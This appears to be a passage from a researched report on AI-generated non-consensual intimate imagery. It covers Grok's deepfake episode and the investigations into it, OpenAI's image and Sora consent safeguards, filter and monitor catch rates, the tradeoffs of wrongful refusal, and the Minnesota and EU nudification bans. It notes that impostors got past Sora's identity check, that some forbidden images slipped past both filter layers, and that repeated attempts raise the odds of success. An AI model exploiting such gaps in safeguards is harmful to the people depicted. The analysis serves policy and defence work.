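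IBTimes UK's account of the Wired investigation also contains the best evidence that the restrictions helped. Researchers told Wired that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had noticeably declined on X. Users of AI deepfake forums, who have little reason to exaggerate xAI's safeguards, were complaining about tighter moderation. However, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter that misses an explicit warning is unlikely to detect a lack of consent when the user doesn't mention it.

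### Whether the user or the developer should answer

Musk's statement of 3 January is still the clearest expression of xAI's position that people who request illegal images should be held responsible for them. The company's terms forbid using Grok for abuse. When St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January over deepfakes of her, the company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service.

Users choose the victim and type the request, and many countries punish them for it. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A hosted service's logs could also help the police.

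Punishing users depends on victims' complaints, though, and these reveal only a small part of the harm. Musk's rule also covered only illegal content, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is legal in many places. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request, but Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify.

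The company's position is weakest on who made the pictures, because its own model produced them and its own account published them. An ordinary social network hosts what its users upload, and American law generally shields it from liability for that content. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that this was the first time a platform had generated non-consensual pornography at scale, and called the liability murky.

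After a five-month investigation, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, rejected the companies' position. He found that xAI and X Corp. had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about the harm (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). He held them responsible because they provide the service that collects people's personal information and generates the deepfakes. The companies told him they had since added technical blocks and more active checks, but he concluded that they had not shown that these worked. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the finding as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

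Dufresne judged the release itself, based on what the companies had done before it. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that he recommended suspending the Grok function until comprehensive safeguards were in place, but could not compel the companies to comply. The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do.

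### Lawsuits and legal costs

St. Clair's case was the first of several. In March a class action in federal court in California alleged that users had also altered pictures of apparent minors. Vergnolle notes later accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and left out industry-standard guardrails. None of these allegations amounts to a ruling against the company. xAI has itself sued Minnesota over a state law aimed at nudification.

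SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose products now include Grok, filed for a stock market listing in May 2026. It had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, which is the best-known estimate of the episode's cost. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, only some of those potential losses relate to complaints about Grok's sexualised images, though IBTimes UK describes the whole sum as covering liabilities tied to Grok. The figure is the balance as of December 2025, when the surge had barely begun. It therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the episode will cost.

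SpaceX also told investors that the "Spicy" mode and similar features brought heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", but it kept the mode. In April, Reuters had reported the company's warning that it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations. A company must list such risks before selling shares, so the warnings don't indicate regret, but they do show that SpaceX's lawyers consider the permissive settings a large enough financial risk to mention.

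### The British and European investigations in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation has been slow, and the law limits what it can cover. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, to search services and to publishers of pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the act generally does not cover images a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. It could investigate X for letting the pictures spread, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Britain's data protection authority opened its own investigation, which covers both how xAI developed Grok and how it runs it.

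In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age verification could access pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to Grok, and X had corrected it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom is still gathering evidence and must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before it can reach a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As of its 14 October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

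The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Act requires very large platforms to identify such risks themselves. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok. In one, X calls the spread of CSAM on its platform a "low risk item".

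Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X could still argue that Grok is a separate product and does not belong in its reports. If the Commission disagrees with Vergnolle, a platform could escape the duty to assess a risky feature by having a sister company provide it.

The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December 2026. In July it accepted X's proposals for correcting breaches unrelated to Grok, for which it had fined the company €120 million in late 2025. American officials are pressing the EU to enforce the Act less strictly. Vergnolle thinks that if the Commission cannot act where the content is most clearly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. She also doubts that Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools, which took effect that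 same week, as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules.

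## Consent checks for a person's likeness: ChatGPT images and Sora

xAI let people on X alter strangers' photographs and tightened its rules only after millions of pictures had appeared. OpenAI took a middle course with two products. In March 2025 it gave ChatGPT an image generator that could draw living politicians and edit photographs of adults, though its rules forbade erotic pictures. In September 2025 it launched Sora, a video app that was supposed to show living people only if they had recorded themselves and agreed. With ChatGPT, OpenAI limited what a picture could show but did not check whether the person in it had consented. With Sora it tried to do both.

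### Why OpenAI stopped refusing public figures

The new generator was part of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It could rework one or more uploaded photographs into images that could look like real photographs. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that, without safeguards, people could use the generator to alter photographs in ways that hurt the people shown.

OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures in its DALL-E models. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures, under the same rules as edits to uploaded photographs of adults. Those rules prohibited erotic images and some violent and hateful ones, and OpenAI added safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

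Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the company's reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She thought that an AI company's staff should not decide what everyone else may create. Broad refusals feel safe, but they prevent jokes, lessons and satire that nobody then sees. OpenAI also did not want to judge who was important enough to count as a public figure, so it left the choice to the people concerned. Earlier refusals had sometimes been insulting too. When the model declined to make a person in a picture heavier, it implied that being heavy was offensive.

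These are good reasons to allow a cartoon of a president, but weaker reasons to make an opt-out the main protection, since people have to know that the list exists and act before anyone abuses their likeness. The list also covers only people whom the model can already depict. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for ordinary people, who are harder to protect this way. If somebody uploads a private person's photograph, the model can depict her without already knowing what she looks like. OpenAI would have to store a picture of her to recognise her, and voice companies face the same difficulty with lists of blocked voices.

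OpenAI was stricter about children. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, but they could generate realistic pictures of invented children, subject to its other rules. The company trained a classifier to sort uploads into photographs of adults, photographs of children and everything else, and set it to classify doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children.

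The same classifier correctly labelled only 77.6% of the 919 realistic pictures of adults. It almost always detected when a picture showed a realistic person, so it must have labelled most of the other 206 adults as children. If people's own photographs resemble the test set, roughly a fifth of adults could not edit pictures of themselves. That is a real drawback, but it seems acceptable because mistaking a child for an adult could produce a sexualised picture of a child.

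### What the 2025 tests measured

OpenAI measured how often the generator avoided producing images that broke the rules and how often it accepted requests that the rules allowed. OpenAI ran each test first with only the filters around the image generator, then with the chat model also able to refuse.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Avoided a forbidden picture | Accepted an allowed request |
|---|---|---|---|
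| Written by outside testers, all topics | Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Written by outside testers, erotic content | Filters only | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Based on real-world use, text only | Filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the testers' prompts, adding the chat model's refusals cut forbidden pictures from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Wrongful refusals were most common for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where the full set of safeguards turned away 20.5% of the allowed requests, which might include a history teacher's request for a picture of a battlefield. For erotic content, forbidden pictures fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. That tradeoff is easier to defend, because wrongly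 refusing someone a picture does less harm than letting through a fake nude of a woman, who cannot undo it.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal affects many people. If one request in 1,000 is abusive and the rates in the last row of the table hold, then out of a million requests the safeguards would stop 932 abusive ones, let 68 through, and refuse about 7,000 legitimate ones. The 7,000 figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because OpenAI drew the test prompts from sensitive topics, and a request for a picture of a cat is less likely to be refused.

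OpenAI published no rate for sexual edits of a real person's picture, the measure that matters most for NCII, because its erotic category mixes invented people with real ones and its real-world prompts contained no uploaded photographs. The company also conceded that some bullying would be apparent only to its target, and invited people to report it through its help centre.

### How Sora recorded consent

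Sora made ten-second clips with sound, and users could post them to a feed inside the app. The first version accepted no photographs with people in them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Anyone who wanted to appear in a video had to go through a separate procedure:

1. The user joined by invitation and recorded a video of themselves from several angles, speaking. As part of this they read out a sequence of numbers, as the software developer Willison (2025) described.
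2. Software checked that a live person was making the recording. OpenAI then used it to reproduce the user's face and voice, and called the result a "cameo" (later a "character").
3. The user chose who could put the character in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could also set conditions, such as no political videos, as OpenAI's *Characters* explains.
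4. Someone with permission wrote a prompt that included the character.
5. The owner could see every video that used it, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the owner could also withdraw permission at any time.

Victims of image abuse often do not know that a picture exists, a problem most safeguards do not address. The fifth step let Sora users see what others had made with their likeness, even before the makers shared it. Giving consent also took more than ticking a box, and users could withdraw it later. The main weakness in the design was that users gave permission to a person, or to everyone, and not for each video. The maker of an unpleasant clip might have saved a copy before the person shown in it deleted it.

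OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's output filters caught 98.4% of forbidden sexual material when a video used someone's likeness and 96.0% when it did not. The filters also correctly allowed 97.6% of harmless videos that used a likeness and 96.2% of those that did not. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts in either test, so it is unclear how reliable these differences are.

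### The first three weeks

Sora reached a million downloads in under five days, even though people needed an invitation to use it. Its users soon made hyper-realistic videos of people who had never recorded a character, among them John F. Kennedy, Princess Diana and Malcolm X. One video showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, and others showed him making racist remarks. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that King's estate complained and that Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

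OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. about two weeks after the launch. The system card had said that Sora would not make videos of public figures from text, so OpenAI had evidently not applied that rule to the dead. It defended depictions of historical figures on free speech grounds but accepted that families should have the final say. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reported that other estates could also ask for a block, so Sora used an opt-out system for the dead. The dead cannot complete a consent check that requires reading numbers aloud, but OpenAI could have asked their heirs first.

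OpenAI failed to enforce a rule it already had for living celebrities. Sora generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he, the union, talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in.

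These failures involved famous people, probably because the model had learned their faces and voices from its training data and could reproduce them without an upload. The ban on uploading photographs of people protected private individuals better, since the model had no other way to learn what they looked like.

A third problem was that impostors could pass the identity check. Researchers at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to register as them. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that they succeeded within 24 hours with everyone they tried. OpenAI responded that the researchers had built a sophisticated system. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. Colman has a product to sell, and Reality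 Defender did not say how many people it had impersonated, but even a few successes show that impostors could pass the check.

Reading numbers aloud, like the spoken statements that some voice companies require, offers little protection against software that can make a copied face speak new words. An impostor who passed this check in Sora would presumably have owned the fake character, and so would have chosen who could use it and seen the drafts, while the real person would have received no notice.

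Willison described a smaller flaw. Users could write how their own character should look, but the software applied that text to the whole video, so it could change how everyone else looked or spoke. The examples were comic, but they show that people who lent their likeness also gained some influence over other people's videos.

### Accepting photographs, then closing the app

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the rule that had protected private individuals best, letting users upload photographs of family and friends to make videos if they declared that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that these videos had stricter filters than videos with characters, and stricter ones still if a photograph showed someone young. It also let character owners turn on further limits, for example against embarrassing situations.

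The declaration was the same kind of check as the tick box Consumer Reports had criticised in voice cloning. The person in the photograph might not have a Sora account, and OpenAI described no way for someone without one to learn of the video. The stricter filters would still have stopped many sexual videos, but a user who lied about consent could make a humiliating video that broke none of the filters' rules.

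OpenAI had hardly any time to find out what users would do with this, because it announced the next day that it was closing Sora. It ended the app on 26 April and scheduled the service for outside developers to end on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The company gave commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products. The closure therefore isn't evidence of whether the consent checks worked. OpenAI's September 2025 and March 2026 descriptions of Sora's safeguards contain no figures for how often people misused a likeness in the app.

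Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that OpenAI had also dropped its plans for video inside ChatGPT. Civil society critics objected that people harmed by Sora still had no redress. Closing a hosted service stops new videos but does not remove the ones people have already copied elsewhere.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing transferring it to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), which cites The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The start-up would sell tools to film-makers. It was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights. If it did, the new owner would have to rebuild the filters and consent records or do without them.

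### The layers of a hosted safeguard

ChatGPT's image generator remains available, and OpenAI has published more about its defences than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives separate results for two layers of defence. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had written to produce forbidden ones, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 its safeguards would have stopped.

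Software checks the request before the model generates an image. This takes little computing power and stops people who ask openly for harmful images. It would have stopped 529 of the 685 pictures, or 77.2%. Because the check depends on what the user writes, it can miss a harmful request that contains only ordinary words, as many of those made to Grok did.

OpenAI also compares photographs that users upload with a database of known CSAM, rejects and reports confirmed matches, and bans the account. Because this comparison cannot recognise new material, one classifier looks for that and another estimates whether the person is a child. In September 2026 OpenAI described a further check that considers the photograph and the request together. For example, "make it shorter" is harmless with a picture of a table but suspicious with a picture of a woman in a dress. This kind of check is the obvious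 way to address requests like those made to Grok, but OpenAI has published no separate figure for how well it works.

After the model makes a picture, a second AI model checks it, along with the inputs, before the user sees the picture. In the April test, this monitor caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures, or 87.3%. It can catch a sexual picture that came from an innocent-looking request, but it cannot determine who the person in the picture is or whether she agreed, and a picture that breaks no general rule may still be cruel to her.

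The two layers together caught 658 pictures, or 96.1%, and missed 27. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have missed only about 20 (12.7% of 22.8% of 685). The request check did a little worse on the pictures that the image check missed, catching 69% of them. Some prompts are evidently difficult for both, so multiplying the filters' error rates can underestimate how many pictures get past both.

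OpenAI also tested a slower "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before drawing. The filters missed a larger share of forbidden pictures in this mode, 12.5%, but the model made far fewer of them because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. As a result, 0.8% of its pictures were forbidden and undetected, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary mode. A developer can therefore reduce harm by changing the model as well as by adding filters.

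Limits on accounts matter because people can try again. If each attempt had a 0.9% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a user would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in 100 attempts. OpenAI could suspend the account long before the hundredth attempt, but only after the first few, and the user might open another account. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told TIME that requiring verified identification would make offenders easier to trace, but everyone would lose their anonymity.

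Provenance marks are the last layer, and they work only after a picture has left the service. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a signed record of the file's origin that follows a standard shared by many companies. Downloaded Sora videos also had a visible moving watermark. Since September 2026 OpenAI has used SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. SynthID complements the metadata, which can be lost when somebody copies or converts the file, because it is part of the picture itself.

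If the service that made the image had marked it, the mark could help the woman who asked Flynn and colleagues how she could prove that a fake nude was not her. Marks help viewers less, because viewers rarely check them. The Verge pointed out that to read the C2PA record, a viewer has to either save a file and upload it to a special website or install a browser extension, and that SynthID was no simpler to use. A missing mark does not prove that a picture is real, because other tools add none. Marks also don't show whether the person pictured consented.

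### Putting the same requests to several models

Test scores help people choose between products only if the products are tested on the same requests. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested three of its own models on the same requests. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of Images 2.5. The last three columns cover only the sexual prompts.

| Model | Forbidden picture shown, all topics | Harmless picture shown | Request or picture blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
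|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |

OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between Sunburst and Images 2.0 in how often they showed forbidden pictures. On sexual prompts, Sunburst's rate was a quarter of Images 2.0's, but the percentages fit a set of only 193 prompts, of which four got through with the older model and one with the newer. The blocking figures are more informative. Across all topics, the models produced a harmless picture for about three-quarters of the abusive prompts, but for sexual prompts the filters had to block almost nine in ten. Someone who obtained the weights without the filters might therefore find the model much less safe than ChatGPT.

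Images 2.0 showed forbidden images in 1.64% of cases here and 0.9% in April, presumably because the prompts or the grading differed. Two companies' own figures therefore cannot be compared, even if both are honest. The 2026 system cards also omit the rate of wrongful refusals, which OpenAI published in 2025. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a company lowered its share of forbidden images by refusing more of everything. Users do notice refusals, and one complained in *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that OpenAI's API rejected image requests that ChatGPT always accepted.

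The evidence on Google is thinner. When Google released an experimental image generator in its Gemini 2.0 Flash model in early 2025, people found that it had few safeguards and used it to remove watermarks and draw copyrighted characters, according to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's image generation feature gets an upgrade*. Neither use shows how the generator handled intimate images. Wired's 2026 comparison of chatbots did cover intimate images, and only Gemini fulfilled a sexualised request, but the comparison involved too few requests to give a refusal rate for any company.

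A fair test would give each product the same few hundred requests, with uploaded photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. It would also need harmless edits, such as changing a coat or retouching a wedding picture, so that a product that refused everything would not score best.

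## Laws aimed at the makers: Minnesota and the European Union

Lawmakers had mostly let AI companies decide how to restrict their own tools. OpenAI decided how many forbidden pictures its filters could miss, and xAI launched an image editor with very few filters. Laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covered the people who made or shared the pictures and the websites that displayed them. In 2026, Minnesota and the European Union began to regulate the tools as well.

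### Why removal comes late

The main American federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement.

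The 48 hours begin when the victim asks for removal, so she has to know about the picture first. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Mallory Jones, whose Instagram photographs a man turned into fake sexual images and posted on several pornography sites under her name. The posts gained hundreds of thousands of views each, and a faster deadline would not have helped during the more than seven months before she learned of them.

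An audit of Members of the European Parliament in October 2026 identified 46 women who were depicted in such material or associated with it, so fewer than 46 may appear in pictures. Politicians have staff who can search for abuse and write to websites, but most victims have no such help. Europe's strictest duties on harmful content also fall on the largest platforms, while a small site that makes its money from fake nudes has little reason to answer a removal request.

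Criminal law has a similar gap, because the police need a person they can identify and reach. Evidence given to Minnesota's legislators indicated that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. Platforms also cannot remove a picture that its maker never posts.

Because of these problems, some American states now regulate the tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift from penalising individuals to restricting the services used to make the images. Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services, but Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright.

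### What Minnesota's law forbids

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that the same friend, a man they had trusted, had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. He had used a family photo from the private Facebook account of one of the women, Jessica Guistolise. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify the other victims. The legislature passed the bill, HF 1606, by a combined vote of 197 to 1. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

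The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines a picture or video as "nudified" if someone has altered or generated it to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part is that person's. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals. The law can therefore apply to pictures that many people would not call nude.

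The ban applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify a picture, and they must not nudify a picture for the user. Nobody may advertise a service that nudifies pictures. The ban applies whatever the service's main purpose, so it covers general image editors such as Grok's as well as specialised nudification apps.

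Minnesota's prohibition does not depend on whether the person pictured agreed, whether the company meant any harm, or how hard it tried to prevent the picture. A company can pay up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. In OpenAI's April 2026 test, 0.9% of the pictures made from deliberately harmful prompts were both forbidden and undetected. If a service failed at that rate on 1,000 nudification requests from Minnesota, it would let through about nine pictures and face a maximum penalty of $4.5 million. A court could set a much lower penalty, but good filters alone would not protect the company from liability.

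Victims can also sue, in their home county, for up to three times their actual damages plus punitive damages. This helps a woman in Duluth who wants to sue a company in California, but much less if the operator is anonymous or has no assets within reach of an American court.

The main exemption is for services that need the user's technical skill, which the law defines as substantial, individual skill and judgement by a human creator who controls the result. Photoshop, used by hand, is the obvious example. The exemption means the law does not cover ordinary editing software. It also fits the evidence on perpetrators, many of whom would never have learned to fake a photograph by hand.

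The law's effect on open-weight models is less clear. The ban covers software that users download, which suggests that publishing weights could break it. But a developer may no longer "control" a copy on somebody else's computer, and a user who has to install a model and train it on a person's face might be exercising technical skill, while someone who types a sentence into a website built on the same model is not. The law therefore applies more clearly to the website's operator than to the developer of the weights.

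### From the lawsuit to a one-sentence order

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. On 29 July it asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. Frank (2026), in his *Order*, noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and inferred that the harm was not immediate.

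xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement for as long as the lawsuit lasted. To get one, a company has to show more than a good legal argument. The judge weighs its chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer in the meantime, the harm that an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. Frank refused again on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

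The delay counted against xAI here too. Frank wrote that a company that genuinely feared such harm would have acted faster. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) makes clear that he did not decide whether the law violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. Minnesota did win on the injunction, as newspapers reported, but mainly because xAI was slow.

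xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to suspend the law while the appeal went ahead, and Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported his third refusal on 9 September.

But the Eighth Circuit in St. Louis, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction on 2 October for the duration of the appeal. Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, reported that the order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win on free speech, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the harm. The order is therefore only weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

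MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the law as on hold, but xAI's original motion asked for protection only for xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota could still pursue the specialised nudification sites, which have not challenged the law. The October order appears to be the latest ruling in the case as of early December.

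### Whether an image tool is speech

xAI concedes that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and spreading nude images of others without consent. Its complaint is that the law restricts far more than that. According to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026), the complaint includes satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk himself in scant clothing. Gizmodo mentions another example, two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law makes no exception for art, science, medicine or journalism, that it bans pictures to which the person has agreed, and that it punishes a company that forbids nudification and enforces the rule.

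Whether the law survives depends largely on how strictly the courts examine it. If it restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally pass strict scrutiny by showing that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Few laws pass this test. If the law is neutral about content, the state only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which allows some unnecessary restriction as long as it is not substantial.

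Minnesota argues that neither test is needed, because the law regulates a product. It says xAI supplies a tool that its users speak with, so the company has no speech of its own to protect. The state's memorandum relies on a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on software that breaks copy protection. That court compared trafficking in such software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which has little to do with reading the books. Another court found no protected expression in computer code for 3D-printed guns.

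The comparison with lock picks helps Minnesota but is imperfect. A ban on lock picks applies regardless of which book a burglar wants to steal, whereas HF 1606 separates lawful tools from unlawful ones by what appears in the picture. An editor that replaces a coat with a jumper is legal, but it becomes illegal when it replaces the coat with bare skin. The state replies that the law targets a harmful use of nudity and not any idea the picture expresses, since it treats a politician and a pop star alike. A court could accept that, but the argument is harder to make than the comparison suggests.

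The state also argues that xAI cannot represent its users' interests, because the company already bans people who want nudified pictures and has sued some of them. This argument works for users who want to abuse somebody, but it is weaker for those who want the satirical or consensual pictures that xAI says its rules allow, because the company and those users want the same thing.

Minnesota argues that its law excludes parody because it covers only believable pictures, and nobody could reasonably take parody as fact. That is convincing for a cartoon but less so for a photorealistic picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, where viewers may know that the scene is a joke and still assume that the chest is really his. Minnesota also argues that satirists can use Photoshop instead, which shows that the state expects the law to affect some satire.

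Minnesota distinguishes a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo, who chose to appear that way, from a fully clothed person whom software puts in one, and says the ban covers only the second. This reading would cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026, which do not show nudity and might fall outside the federal removal law. It fits the injury well, because the women in them did not choose to be seen like that. But it also strengthens xAI's claim that the ban extends beyond nude pictures. The state suggested that the federal court ask Minnesota's Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if the answer is unclear.

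On consensual pictures, Minnesota answers that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. That covers most cases, but it doesn't help an adult performer who wants to edit her existing pictures with AI, as some of the people who asked Grok for revealing edits in January were doing. The state thinks this loss is small compared with the abuse, and I doubt many legislators would disagree, but a court applying strict scrutiny would have to ask whether the law could have made an exception for consent.

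xAI says that less restrictive laws already exist, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own law on deepfakes. The state compares this to "setting out buckets rather than simply staunching the leak". It cites xAI's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests. These show that a great many people have tried to misuse the tool. They don't show how many abusive pictures it produced, since a company can also report an upload or a request that it blocked.

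Neither side has counted the lawful pictures that the ban would stop, and the lack of a count may decide the case. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it against the company. To win that kind of challenge, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and so far it has offered examples but no numbers.

No court has yet given a reasoned answer on whether Minnesota's HF 1606 violates the First Amendment or whether offering an image generator counts as speech. Courts also have not settled how HF 1606 fits with section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. HF 1606 does not change that protection, but xAI would have difficulty claiming it because its own model makes the pictures.

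### How xAI changed Grok in the state

While the law was in force, Grok worked differently in Minnesota. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI told the court it had disabled the nudification capability for users in the state and added restrictions by location, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%.

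The changes helped the state's case, because a company that can switch off one function in one place has trouble proving that the law causes it irreparable harm. They also suggest that a developer can restrict an image editor without withdrawing it.

The 10% is harder to interpret. Some of the extra blocked requests may have been for restored family photographs or satire, which xAI had warned would suffer. Others may have broken xAI's existing rules but previously got past its filters. Without a sample of the blocked prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether the law mostly stopped abuse or harmless edits. Users can also easily evade location controls by disguising where they are, so the controls will mainly deter casual users.

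### The European ban

The European Union's ban on nudification apps is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who steered a package of amendments to the Act.

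*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises two entries that the amendments add to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The first bans supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic pictures, video or sound of a recognisable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in a sexual act, without their consent. It also covers altering existing material. The second covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

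Unlike Minnesota, the EU makes an exception for consent, but the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A box the user ticks to say that the person in the photograph agreed would hardly meet this standard, because the consent has to come from that person. Even the permission Sora's users gave might not have been specific enough for a sexual video, since it did not apply to each clip separately.

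The ban also covers sound, so it could apply to a voice clone used in a sexual recording. But it may miss much of what happened on X in January. If "intimate parts" has its ordinary meaning, a picture that puts a woman in a bikini would not qualify.

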